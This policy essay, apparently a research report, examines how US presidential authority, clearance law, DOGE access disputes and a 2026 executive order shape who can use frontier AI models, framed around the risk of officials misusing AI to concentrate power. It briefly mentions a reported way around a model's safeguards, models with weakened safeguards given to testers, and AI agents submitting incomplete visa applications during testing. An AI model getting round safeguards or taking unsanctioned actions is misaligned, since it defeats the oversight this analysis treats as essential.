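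Congress has legislated mostly about other risks. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, and to report back by early 2027. The intelligence authorisation act passed with it directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign adversaries. The previous year's defence act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these provisions requires an agency to tell Congress which officials can use its strongest models, or whether any of them have versions without guardrails.

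The House Intelligence Committee focused on theft in July 2026. Former officials told it that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. Governments usually respond to this danger with tighter secrecy, which could also leave fewer members of Congress able to find out what people who still have access to the technology are doing with it.

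## How presidential authority and informal channels bypass the controls

Vetting staff, reviewers and congressional committees can enforce only the rules that bind an official. A senior official may escape those rules lawfully, because the President is exempt from some of them and can exempt other people. An official may also bypass them informally by pressuring the person who runs a system or moving a discussion to a private phone. A court or an inspector general can condemn these informal workarounds as breaches, but can do much less about a lawful presidential exemption.

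### Why the rules stop at the President

President Clinton's 1995 order on access to classified information does not count the President and Vice President as employees, so it does not require them to undergo a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement or let investigators obtain their bank records. It also does not require them to check a recipient's clearance and need to know, so a president can share classified information with an uncleared friend without violating the order.

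There are sensible reasons for the exemption. If a vetting office could refuse a president access, civil servants would have a veto over the result of an election. The order also rests on the President's own authority, so a president who disliked one of its rules could amend it. But the exemption also means that neither vetting nor need-to-know applies to the person best placed to carry out an executive coup.

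In practice the exemption extends well beyond two people, because the President can decide who else gets access and courts seldom interfere. Courts hold back largely because of a 1988 case about a labourer at a submarine base.

### What *Egan* decided

Thomas Egan worked at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him the clearance his job required and dismissed him. He had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, had not disclosed two earlier firearms convictions, and had admitted to past drinking problems. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court considered whether the law allowed the board to judge the merits of the Navy's clearance decision.

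The justices ruled five to three that the board could check only that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed the proper procedures. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one means predicting whether a person might compromise secrets, and he thought an outside body without expertise could not reasonably second-guess that prediction. He added that the President's power to control access to national security information comes mainly from the role of commander in chief and exists without any grant from Congress.

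Government lawyers have relied heavily on that last point, including when resisting congressional requests for classified information. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that they read too much into it. The case was about what Congress intended in a federal employment statute, and the Justice Department's own brief described it that way. Blackmun also wrote that courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". On Fisher's reading, the President may act where Congress has been silent but not against a law it has passed.

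Congress has used this opening cautiously. A 2014 law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but it gives employees no right to sue over the merits of the decision, so they have to complain within the executive branch.

Courts have also disagreed over whether *Egan* bars constitutional claims. A few months after the ruling, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a man whom the CIA had dismissed for being gay bring constitutional claims against the agency. But in 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a stricter view in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*. Lee had lost his FBI clearance after failing three polygraph tests, and claimed that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said. The judges held that *Egan* barred all his claims, including the constitutional ones. According to Notice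 & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, they distinguished *Webster* because it concerned an agency head's statutory power to dismiss staff.

The *Lee* decision matters because many national security disputes reach the court that issued it. An essay in a Stanford Law Review symposium, *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, argues that the decision ended the limited judicial review that *Egan* and *Webster* had left available. *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* is more hopeful because several judges in Washington have shown interest in reconsidering or at least clarifying the doctrine.

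National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains that courts in employment cases generally ask whether they would have to reassess someone's trustworthiness. In 2026 an appeals court let a guard at an Energy Department facility challenge a decision that he was medically or physically unfit for duty, because the decision did not concern whether he would keep secrets. In 2024 another court refused to consider most of a lawsuit by Dana Johnson, who said that the defence contractor Raytheon had fired him for raising concerns about its work for the Navy. The Navy had found that Johnson committed security violations, and the court could not decide whether Raytheon's reasons were a pretext without questioning that finding. One judge dissented, objecting to extending *Egan* to a private company's alleged retaliation.

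An engineer who lost her clearance after objecting to a general's use of an AI system could face the same obstacle. A court might refuse to consider whether the security charge against her was an excuse.

### Clearances from a White House list

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump used his authority to give people access to secrets before their vetting was complete. His memorandum (Federal Register, 2025) granted immediate interim TS/SCI clearances for up to six months to everyone on a list from the White House Counsel, the President's chief lawyer. It also gave them access to the facilities and technology they needed for their jobs. The Counsel could add names later and revoke anyone's interim clearance.

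Trump said the reason was a backlog in clearing new staff of the Executive Office of the President, who could not do their work because they could not enter the White House complex or use its systems. He blamed the Biden administration for the delays.

Lindy Kyzer, a vice president at ClearanceJobs, questioned this explanation in Defense One's *Trump wants a faster security clearance process, too*. She thought "backlog" was almost certainly the wrong word. The government had a real backlog in 2018, when more than 725,000 cases were pending, but the FBI had no comparable backlog of untouched cases in 2025. Kyzer accepted that the President had a constitutional right to clear the people he wanted, and she thought the memorandum was mainly an exercise of that right.

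The memorandum omitted all of Clinton's conditions for interim access, such as minimum checks and a recorded justification. It let a presidential appointee choose who received clearance. Orpett (2025) noted in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees* that it granted the highest level of clearance without full investigations.

NOTUS's *Trump's Rush List for Security Clearances Poses Risks* reports that members of the Senate Intelligence Committee said they had not seen the list and did not know how many people were on it. Republican senators admitted that skipping the checks could be dangerous, but most defended Trump, saying the delays had left him little choice.

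Many of the people on the list may have been ordinary staff with late paperwork, and their clearances did expire. But the Counsel's power to revoke access at will gives people on such a list a reason to stay in favour. Because the memorandum covered technology as well as documents, a president could use a similar one to choose who may operate a very capable AI system in the White House.

### Taking clearances away from critics

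A president can use the same authority to take access away. On the day of the memorandum, Trump also rescinded the clearances of 50 people who had signed a letter linking the story about Hunter Biden's laptop to a Russian information operation. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) lists later revocations. In March 2025 the White House announced revocations for nearly 20 people, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, named 37 more on social media.

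Frank Kendall, who ran the Air Force under Biden and has criticised Trump in print, lost his clearance on 7 August 2026. A Pentagon spokesman said on social media that Kendall had disclosed classified information about Air Force One to a media outlet. Kendall denies it and plans to sue along with other people who have lost clearances. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, told Military Times that the Pentagon had not identified the information or made any contact apart from the post. Revocation would be a normal response if Kendall did leak classified information. But without the written explanation the ordinary process provides, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon was protecting information or punishing a critic.

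In March and April 2025, Trump also issued orders against law firms that had employed his investigators or worked for his opponents. According to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026), the orders suspended the lawyers' clearances, ended federal contracts and barred employees from federal buildings. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, Susman Godfrey and WilmerHale sued, and all four won in the lower courts. Nine other firms made deals with the White House to avoid similar treatment, promising hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. More firms therefore gave in to the threat than fought it in court, even though every judge who ruled on the orders found them unconstitutional.

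Zaid's own case deals most directly with clearances. He represents whistleblowers and intelligence officers, which often requires access to classified information, and Trump revoked his access in March 2025. The government argued that the courts could not review the decision. Quoting an earlier appeals ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) replied in December that wide discretion warrants deference but "not immunity from judicial review of constitutional claims".

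Judge Amir Ali still had to explain why *Egan* and *Lee* did not block Zaid's claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, he reasoned that Zaid was challenging how the government had revoked his clearance, with no individual assessment, and was not asking the court to judge whether he could keep a secret. Ali found that the revocation was probably retaliation for Zaid's choice of clients, and that it probably violated his right to due process and his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice. Zaid got his access back in January 2026.

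This reasoning protects people from summary revocation, but perhaps not from more careful retaliation. An administration could briefly assess each critic, record a concern about judgement or discretion, and then argue that *Egan* bars any review.

The government appealed. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to abandon its appeals against the four firms, then changed its mind. The court allowed it to continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. In its brief against Zaid, the government argued that the judge had intruded on presidential authority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). Three judges heard the cases on 14 May.

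Judge Cornelia Pillard asked the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Kambli agreed that no court could review that and that the only remedies would be impeachment, an election or a new law. The government took the same view of a revocation based on race or religion, or on someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. The 1995 order on access forbids discrimination by race or religion, but on this view no court could enforce that ban.

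Paul Clement, who represents the firms, replied that the orders had skipped the 13-step analysis the executive branch normally carries out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The clearance provisions may still be the part of the orders most likely to survive. James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group called them one of the government's best chances in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether precedent allowed the court to rule on them at all.

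The appeals court was expected to rule within weeks of the hearing, but on 19 November 2026 Clement was still speaking of its opinion as yet to come. He said he could see the case reaching the Supreme Court, especially if the judges disagreed (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). Two days earlier, an order by another judge had become public, requiring the White House to hand over records about the executive orders and the firms' deals (Knezevich, 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*). The American Bar Association is also still pursuing its own suit (Keckley, 2026, *Court Denies Gov't Bid To DQ Susman Godfrey In ABA's Suit*).

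These cases matter for AI because most checks on a secret system depend on people with clearances. An official who discovers that a superior is misusing a model may need a cleared lawyer before saying anything, and a congressional committee may want advice from a retired official who understands the system. A president who can revoke the clearances of both the lawyer and the retired official can weaken those checks without changing the system.

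### The Department of Government Efficiency

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was a team that Trump created on his first day to modernise federal technology and cut waste. The billionaire Elon Musk was its public face. Trump ordered agency heads to give it "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" and to software and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

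The systems at issue in the disputes over DOGE were unclassified, so clearances played little part. But the Privacy Act of 1974 has its own need-to-know rule, which lets an agency's employees see personal records only if their duties require it. The disputes therefore show what happens to such a rule when the White House wants access.

The Treasury's payment systems handle more than $5 trillion a year. In early February 2025 the department gave Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer on its DOGE team, access to several of them. Treasury officials later admitted in court that staff had mistakenly given him permission to change data in one system that he was only supposed to read. They said he had this permission only briefly and changed nothing. They also admitted that he had emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal information to two officials at another agency without approval. On 21 February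 Judge Jeannette Vargas barred the team from the systems, finding that the Treasury had probably acted unlawfully by rushing to give it access. By the end of May she had let team members return if they met conditions such as training.

Judges disagreed about whether the team's broad access to personal records was unlawful. In March 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander blocked its access at the Social Security Administration, which holds records on nearly everyone in the country. She found that the agency had not explained why a search for fraud required unlimited access to personal records, and called the effort a "fishing expedition". The Supreme Court let the access resume in June while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. In August, a federal appeals court sided with the government in a similar dispute over the Treasury, the Education Department and the federal personnel office.

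The government itself disclosed the most serious facts in January 2026, when the Justice Department told Hollander that some of the agency's earlier statements to her were wrong. Team members had shared data through an unapproved outside server, and the agency could not establish what was on it. One member with official access to a national database had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. The agency said it had seen no evidence that the group received its data, but emails suggested that the group might have asked team members to match Social Security records against voter rolls.

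Other claims remain allegations. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, said DOGE staff had put a copy of records on more than 300 million people into a cloud system without independent security oversight. The agency replied that the data was stored in a long-established environment walled off from the internet, and that it knew of no breach.

Daniel Berulis, who worked in information technology at the National Labor Relations Board, made more alarming claims that April. The board handles disputes between unions and employers, including some involving Musk's companies. Berulis alleged that DOGE staff had demanded accounts with the highest privileges, that someone had disabled monitoring tools, and that about ten gigabytes of data had left the network. He also described attempts to log in from a Russian internet address with the correct password for a new account,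 which the system blocked. A spokesman for the board said that DOGE had not requested or received access at that time, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. If logs are missing, it may be impossible to establish whose version is right.

### The Signal chat about Yemen

In March 2025, senior officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the chat. On the day of the attack, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted when aircraft would take off and bombs would fall.

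In an evaluation published in December, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had sent the details from his personal phone roughly two to four hours before the strikes, and that some of them matched information that the military command in charge had marked Secret. Hegseth said he had judged the details to be unclassified or safe to declassify, and the inspector general accepted that his post gave him the authority to decide this. But the inspector general also found that he had broken the department's rules by using a personal phone for official business and an unapproved app for nonpublic information, and that this had created a risk of the mission failing and pilots being harmed. Hegseth called the report a "total exoneration".

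The inspector general had trouble reconstructing what happened. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. Participants had set the chat to delete some messages automatically, and the department had not kept the copies that federal law requires. Investigators had to rely largely on the version of the chat in *The Atlantic*.

In the chat, senior officials coordinated the use of force on a channel that no agency was logging, and outsiders learned of it only because Waltz added Goldberg by mistake. Public concern was mostly about that leak, but officials planning to misuse an AI system could talk in the same way.

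### How informal access works

These cases are similar enough to show how someone with worse intentions might proceed. None of them was an attempt to seize power, and the government had a lawful aim in looking for fraud.

At the agencies, the bypass began with pressure on the officials who controlled access. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted giving DOGE access to the payment systems. The department put him on leave, and he retired at the end of January 2025. Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, left in February after a similar dispute, and the administration replaced her with Leland Dudek, a mid-level official who had already been helping DOGE. Other officials would have understood, without an explicit threat, that they could lose their positions for resisting. In the Signal case, Hegseth needed no one else's approval because he could decide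 for himself whether his information was secret.

The people asking for access also had loosely defined roles, and a job as broad as "finding waste" can justify almost any request. Trump said publicly that he had put Musk in charge of DOGE, while the White House told a court that Musk was an adviser with no formal authority over it. Tiffany Flick, King's acting chief of staff, said in a sworn statement that the DOGE team never properly explained why it needed such wide access to Social Security's data.

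People then tend to get more access than their task requires. Hollander pointed out that people looking for fraud could start with anonymised records and ask for names only in suspicious cases. Similarly, an adviser who asked to "evaluate" a frontier model might receive administrator rights and a version without guardrails, when an ordinary monitored account would have been enough.

The records needed to establish what happened are often missing, as with Social Security's outside server and the deleted Signal messages. Reviews also usually come late. The Justice Department told Hollander about the server ten months after the team had used it, and the inspector general's report on the Signal chat took almost nine months.

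The courts moved much faster at the Treasury, where a judge first restricted access within about two weeks. They could do so because journalists had reported the dispute and 19 states knew enough to sue. If the dispute had been over a compartmented AI system, the gatekeeper could not lawfully have told a reporter what the system was, and the states would have lacked the facts they needed to sue.

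## Who decides on access to frontier AI in the US government

Outsiders know much less about who can use the strongest AI models before release than the states that sued over the Treasury's payment systems knew about who had gained access to those systems. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a system for deciding who gets this early access to AI models. A developer can offer the government early access to a new model, and together they choose which other organisations may use it before the public does.

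### Why the government wanted early access

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Criminals or foreign spies with a similar model could use such flaws to break into hospitals, banks and power companies. If those organisations get the model first, they can repair their systems before attackers have it. This is the government's main argument, and it is a good one. The executive order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence, and it creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

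By May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with five developers to test unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The center had already run more than 40 evaluations, and the latest agreements allow tests in classified settings. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, presumably so that testers can see what a model could do if someone removed them. Some government staff therefore had something close to a model without safeguards before the order existed.

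The White House considered stricter rules. Tech Policy Press reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory, and that some officials compared their plan to an "FDA for AI". By May the draft made the review voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump declined to sign that version, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

### One model's path to release

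Suppose a developer has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The developer plans to give it to selected customers on 1 March and to everyone else later. If the developer takes part in the scheme, the model goes through five steps.

| Step | Who decides | What is secret | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the benchmark | three departments, including the National Security Agency (NSA) | the tests and the threshold | nobody outside the government has a formal role |
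| Designating the model | the NSA director | the reasoning, except what officials choose to share | the developer, but only informally |
| Government preview | the developer grants access; agencies choose the users | which officials use the model, and for what | the developer, by refusing or bargaining over terms |
| Choosing trusted partners | the developer and the government | the criteria and the list | no appeal for organisations left out |
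| Public release | formally, the developer | any private request for delay | the developer, by refusing |

The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security are responsible for the benchmark, which measures "advanced cyber capabilities", a term the order does not define. A model that was outstanding at persuasion or strategic planning but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although Forethought counts both strengths among the abilities that matter for seizing power. Published tests could help attackers and let developers train a model to score below the threshold, so there is a good reason to keep them secret, but secrecy also prevents outside experts from noticing a badly designed test.

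The developer then asks whether its model is a covered frontier model, meaning one that reaches the threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order sets no deadline for an answer and requires officials to share their assessment only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor, published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, concludes that a developer has limited ability to challenge the result because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. As is usual for executive orders, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer would have to base a lawsuit on another law or the Constitution.

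The developer may not be able to choose who argues its case. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to make sure they have staff with security clearances for the classified evaluations. The executive branch grants those clearances, and courts have rarely reviewed a refusal since *Egan*. The engineer who knows a model best might therefore be refused clearance and never learn why the NSA designated it.

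If the model qualifies, the developer can give it to the government up to 30 days before its first release to other partners. In the example, officials could have it from 30 January. For the next month, only the government and the developer would have it. This is a form of exclusive access, although a modest one if rival models are nearly as good.

Even a brief advantage could be enough for a coup, so the rules for using the model during that month matter a great deal. The order calls for appropriate protections covering confidentiality, "insider-risk" and use, but leaves the details to a separate framework. It does not limit how many officials have access, or require an audit log of what they do or notice to Congress. It also does not specify whether the government receives the public version of the model or one with fewer safeguards.

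The NSA director decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to need special handling. The director also runs the military's cyber operations, and so is one of the officials with the most use for such a model. That doesn't show any improper motive, and few other agencies have the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability. The NSA also depends on developers' cooperation, as its loss of access to Mythos showed.

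On 1 March the trusted partners receive the model. Their purpose under the order is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them and no limit on how long they may have the model before everyone else. The public could therefore get the model months after the government, even though the preview lasts only 30 days.

### What "voluntary" means

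The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. On paper, the developer in the example could skip every step and release its model in January.

According to an essay in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting Congress to pass a new one. The administration defended the order by saying, in remarks quoted by PBS, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It said oversight on that scale would discourage free speech and innovation.

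A developer may still have strong reasons to take part. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalties for staying out, but that developers who do may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trying to become trusted partners themselves. The clause also limits only its own section, so it doesn't stop the government from restricting a model under other laws, including export laws. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for export controls, and the Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act to make developers hand over information.

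### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export law to restrict access to two Anthropic models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a general-use version of its most capable type of model. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for every customer.

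In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision entirely arbitrary. It reports that a warning from Amazon apparently prompted the ban, and that officials had not run a formal test or agreed on a threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

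They could hardly have used the order's procedure, because agencies had until the start of August to write the benchmark. The ban therefore shows that the government could remove a model from the market within hours without using the new system, not that the system failed. Four days later, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

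The legal basis for the ban was doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that these rules fit access to a model poorly, because the model's outputs do not exist until it produces them. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that such potential access does not count as releasing technology. The department might instead have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

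Anthropic complied with the ban without waiting for a court to consider it. Its position was weak because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over contract terms. A group of technology and security executives wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban and assess risks openly. After the G7 summit in mid-June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and the company began working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. Anthropic later restored access to both models.

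The government may have had a good reason for the ban. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the ban may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a justified emergency measure or punishment of a company the administration disliked.

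### Who chose the partners for GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the ban, but at the government's request it released the model to a small group of trusted partners instead. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this bad news and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

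It is unclear how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities the federal government had vetted.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies and other organisations could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices through their programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the report, attributes the claim to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. It also says a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be true, because approving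 a release is different from choosing who gets a model beforehand. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government, but it covers the same story and does not separately confirm it.

The change matters even if officials chose sensible partners, because a government with a say in every developer's list of early users could shut an organisation it dislikes out of all the leading models. When developers choose on their own, a company that one rejects can ask another. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but feared that officials could use it against companies in conflict with the administration. He told PBS that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent".

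The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of how this could affect an election. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, so that only one party had the strongest models before polling day. Nobody has reported anything like this. Such a choice would be hard to justify in public given the order's stated purpose, which is a good reason to publish the list.

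### The August talks and the unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete by the deadline. The next day White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said only companies taking part in the process would see the details.

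The framework is not classified, although the benchmark and thresholds are, according to The Next Web. Even so, Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had no plans to release the framework. According to Axios, the order led people to expect the framework to contain the rules on government access, including confidentiality and insider risk. Outsiders would need to see these rules to judge whether anything stops officials from misusing a model during the 30-day preview.

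Secrecy also put companies outside the meeting at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy because they did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A small developer had to ask the government to find out whether its model needed review. American allies were also unsure whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

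Little had changed by the autumn. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that a place on the trusted-partner list might be one of the most sought-after in corporate America, although companies were confused about the programme. Several senators had written to the administration asking for information. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces give one critic's view.

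### Objections to the arrangement

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order's wording leaves some doubt about this. It lists setting the threshold among the three departments' tasks, then gives the director the power to make "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. On the Federation's reading, nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake.

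The Federation proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE assess the evaluations. The government funds these centres but does not run them, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would test. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

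Outside assessors would probably catch honest errors but be less reliable under political pressure, because the centres depend on contracts with the Department of War, which oversees the NSA. Published criteria would do more to prevent favouritism, since a rejected hospital network could at least point to the standard it had met. Neither proposal would limit what officials do with a model once they have it.

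Dean Ball objects to intelligence agencies controlling access to frontier models. He is an interested party because he works for OpenAI, but people with different interests share some of his concerns. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice, and cites the Fable ban and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion.

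Calling the system licensing is reasonable but somewhat premature. Officials stopped one release and delayed another, and OpenAI waited for their approval, or something close to it, before launching GPT-5.6 widely. But the delay lasted less than two weeks, and no law required OpenAI to accept it. Nobody knows what would have happened if the company had refused, though the government had just shut down a competitor's model.

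Louise Marie Hurel makes a broader criticism in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. She argues that once officials treat access to AI as a matter of national security, fewer people decide who gets it, with less debate and disclosure than ordinary politics requires. Hurel accepts that frontier models raise real security problems and that there are good reasons to give different users different levels of access, but she objects to the order's reliance on a classified threshold and an undisclosed list of partners.

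Hurel compares this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. A published law gives the office these powers and lets it bring in independent experts. The comparison shows that a government can examine powerful models under clearly defined authority. But Hurel also notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access and that nobody has agreed how much access an evaluator needs.

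Hurel suggests applying need-to-know and similar security principles to the government itself. She asks whether a cyber review requires at least 30 days or whether that is only the period negotiators could agree on, whether officials may use a model only to test the capability under review, and whether a developer can withdraw access. The answers directly affect the risk of a coup, because an official with five days to run specified tests on a monitored system could do much less harm than one with a month of unrestricted use.

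She also points out that each developer negotiates with the government alone. A company that objects may therefore not know whether its competitors have already agreed. A common published standard would make it easier for a developer to refuse an improper request, because officials would be asking for something outside the agreed terms.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law that would let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but would require disclosure, allow the courts to review the decision and perhaps let Congress override it. The government could still act in an emergency, and a developer could challenge a restriction outside the administration that imposed it.

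### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's AI strategy. Trump has told officials to call AI "super intelligence". As Director, Clayton already sets the rules on vetting and access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

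Most members of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" come from the administration. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office among the vice chairs. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, take part from outside the administration. The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff on subjects that include cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

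The Force is also considering whether to make developers report security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. In an interview on 17 October, covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, Clayton said Americans wanted the government to play that role. He cited an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Compulsory reporting would give the government more information about what happens inside AI companies, but it would not inform Congress or the public about what happens when an official misuses a model inside the government.

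The Commerce Department's testing centre is the main civilian body with the skills to check the NSA's judgement. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings, while others think the move could bring it more money and attention. The centre has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems work.

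The companies have made further promises under a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors are to monitor model safety, and the companies' new controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Neither commitment requires anyone to check how government officials use the models they receive.

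## Whether tight access prevents or causes concentration of power

Suppose an agency lets 200 people use a very capable model, then cuts the list to 20. There are now 180 fewer people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe, blackmail or hack, or who could use the model to commit crimes. But the agency has also lost 180 people who might have noticed a general using the model against the government, refused to help him, or used the same model to stop him. Supporters and critics of tight access disagree about whether theft and crime are a greater worry than misuse by the 20 people who keep access.

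### Theft and the case for military-grade security

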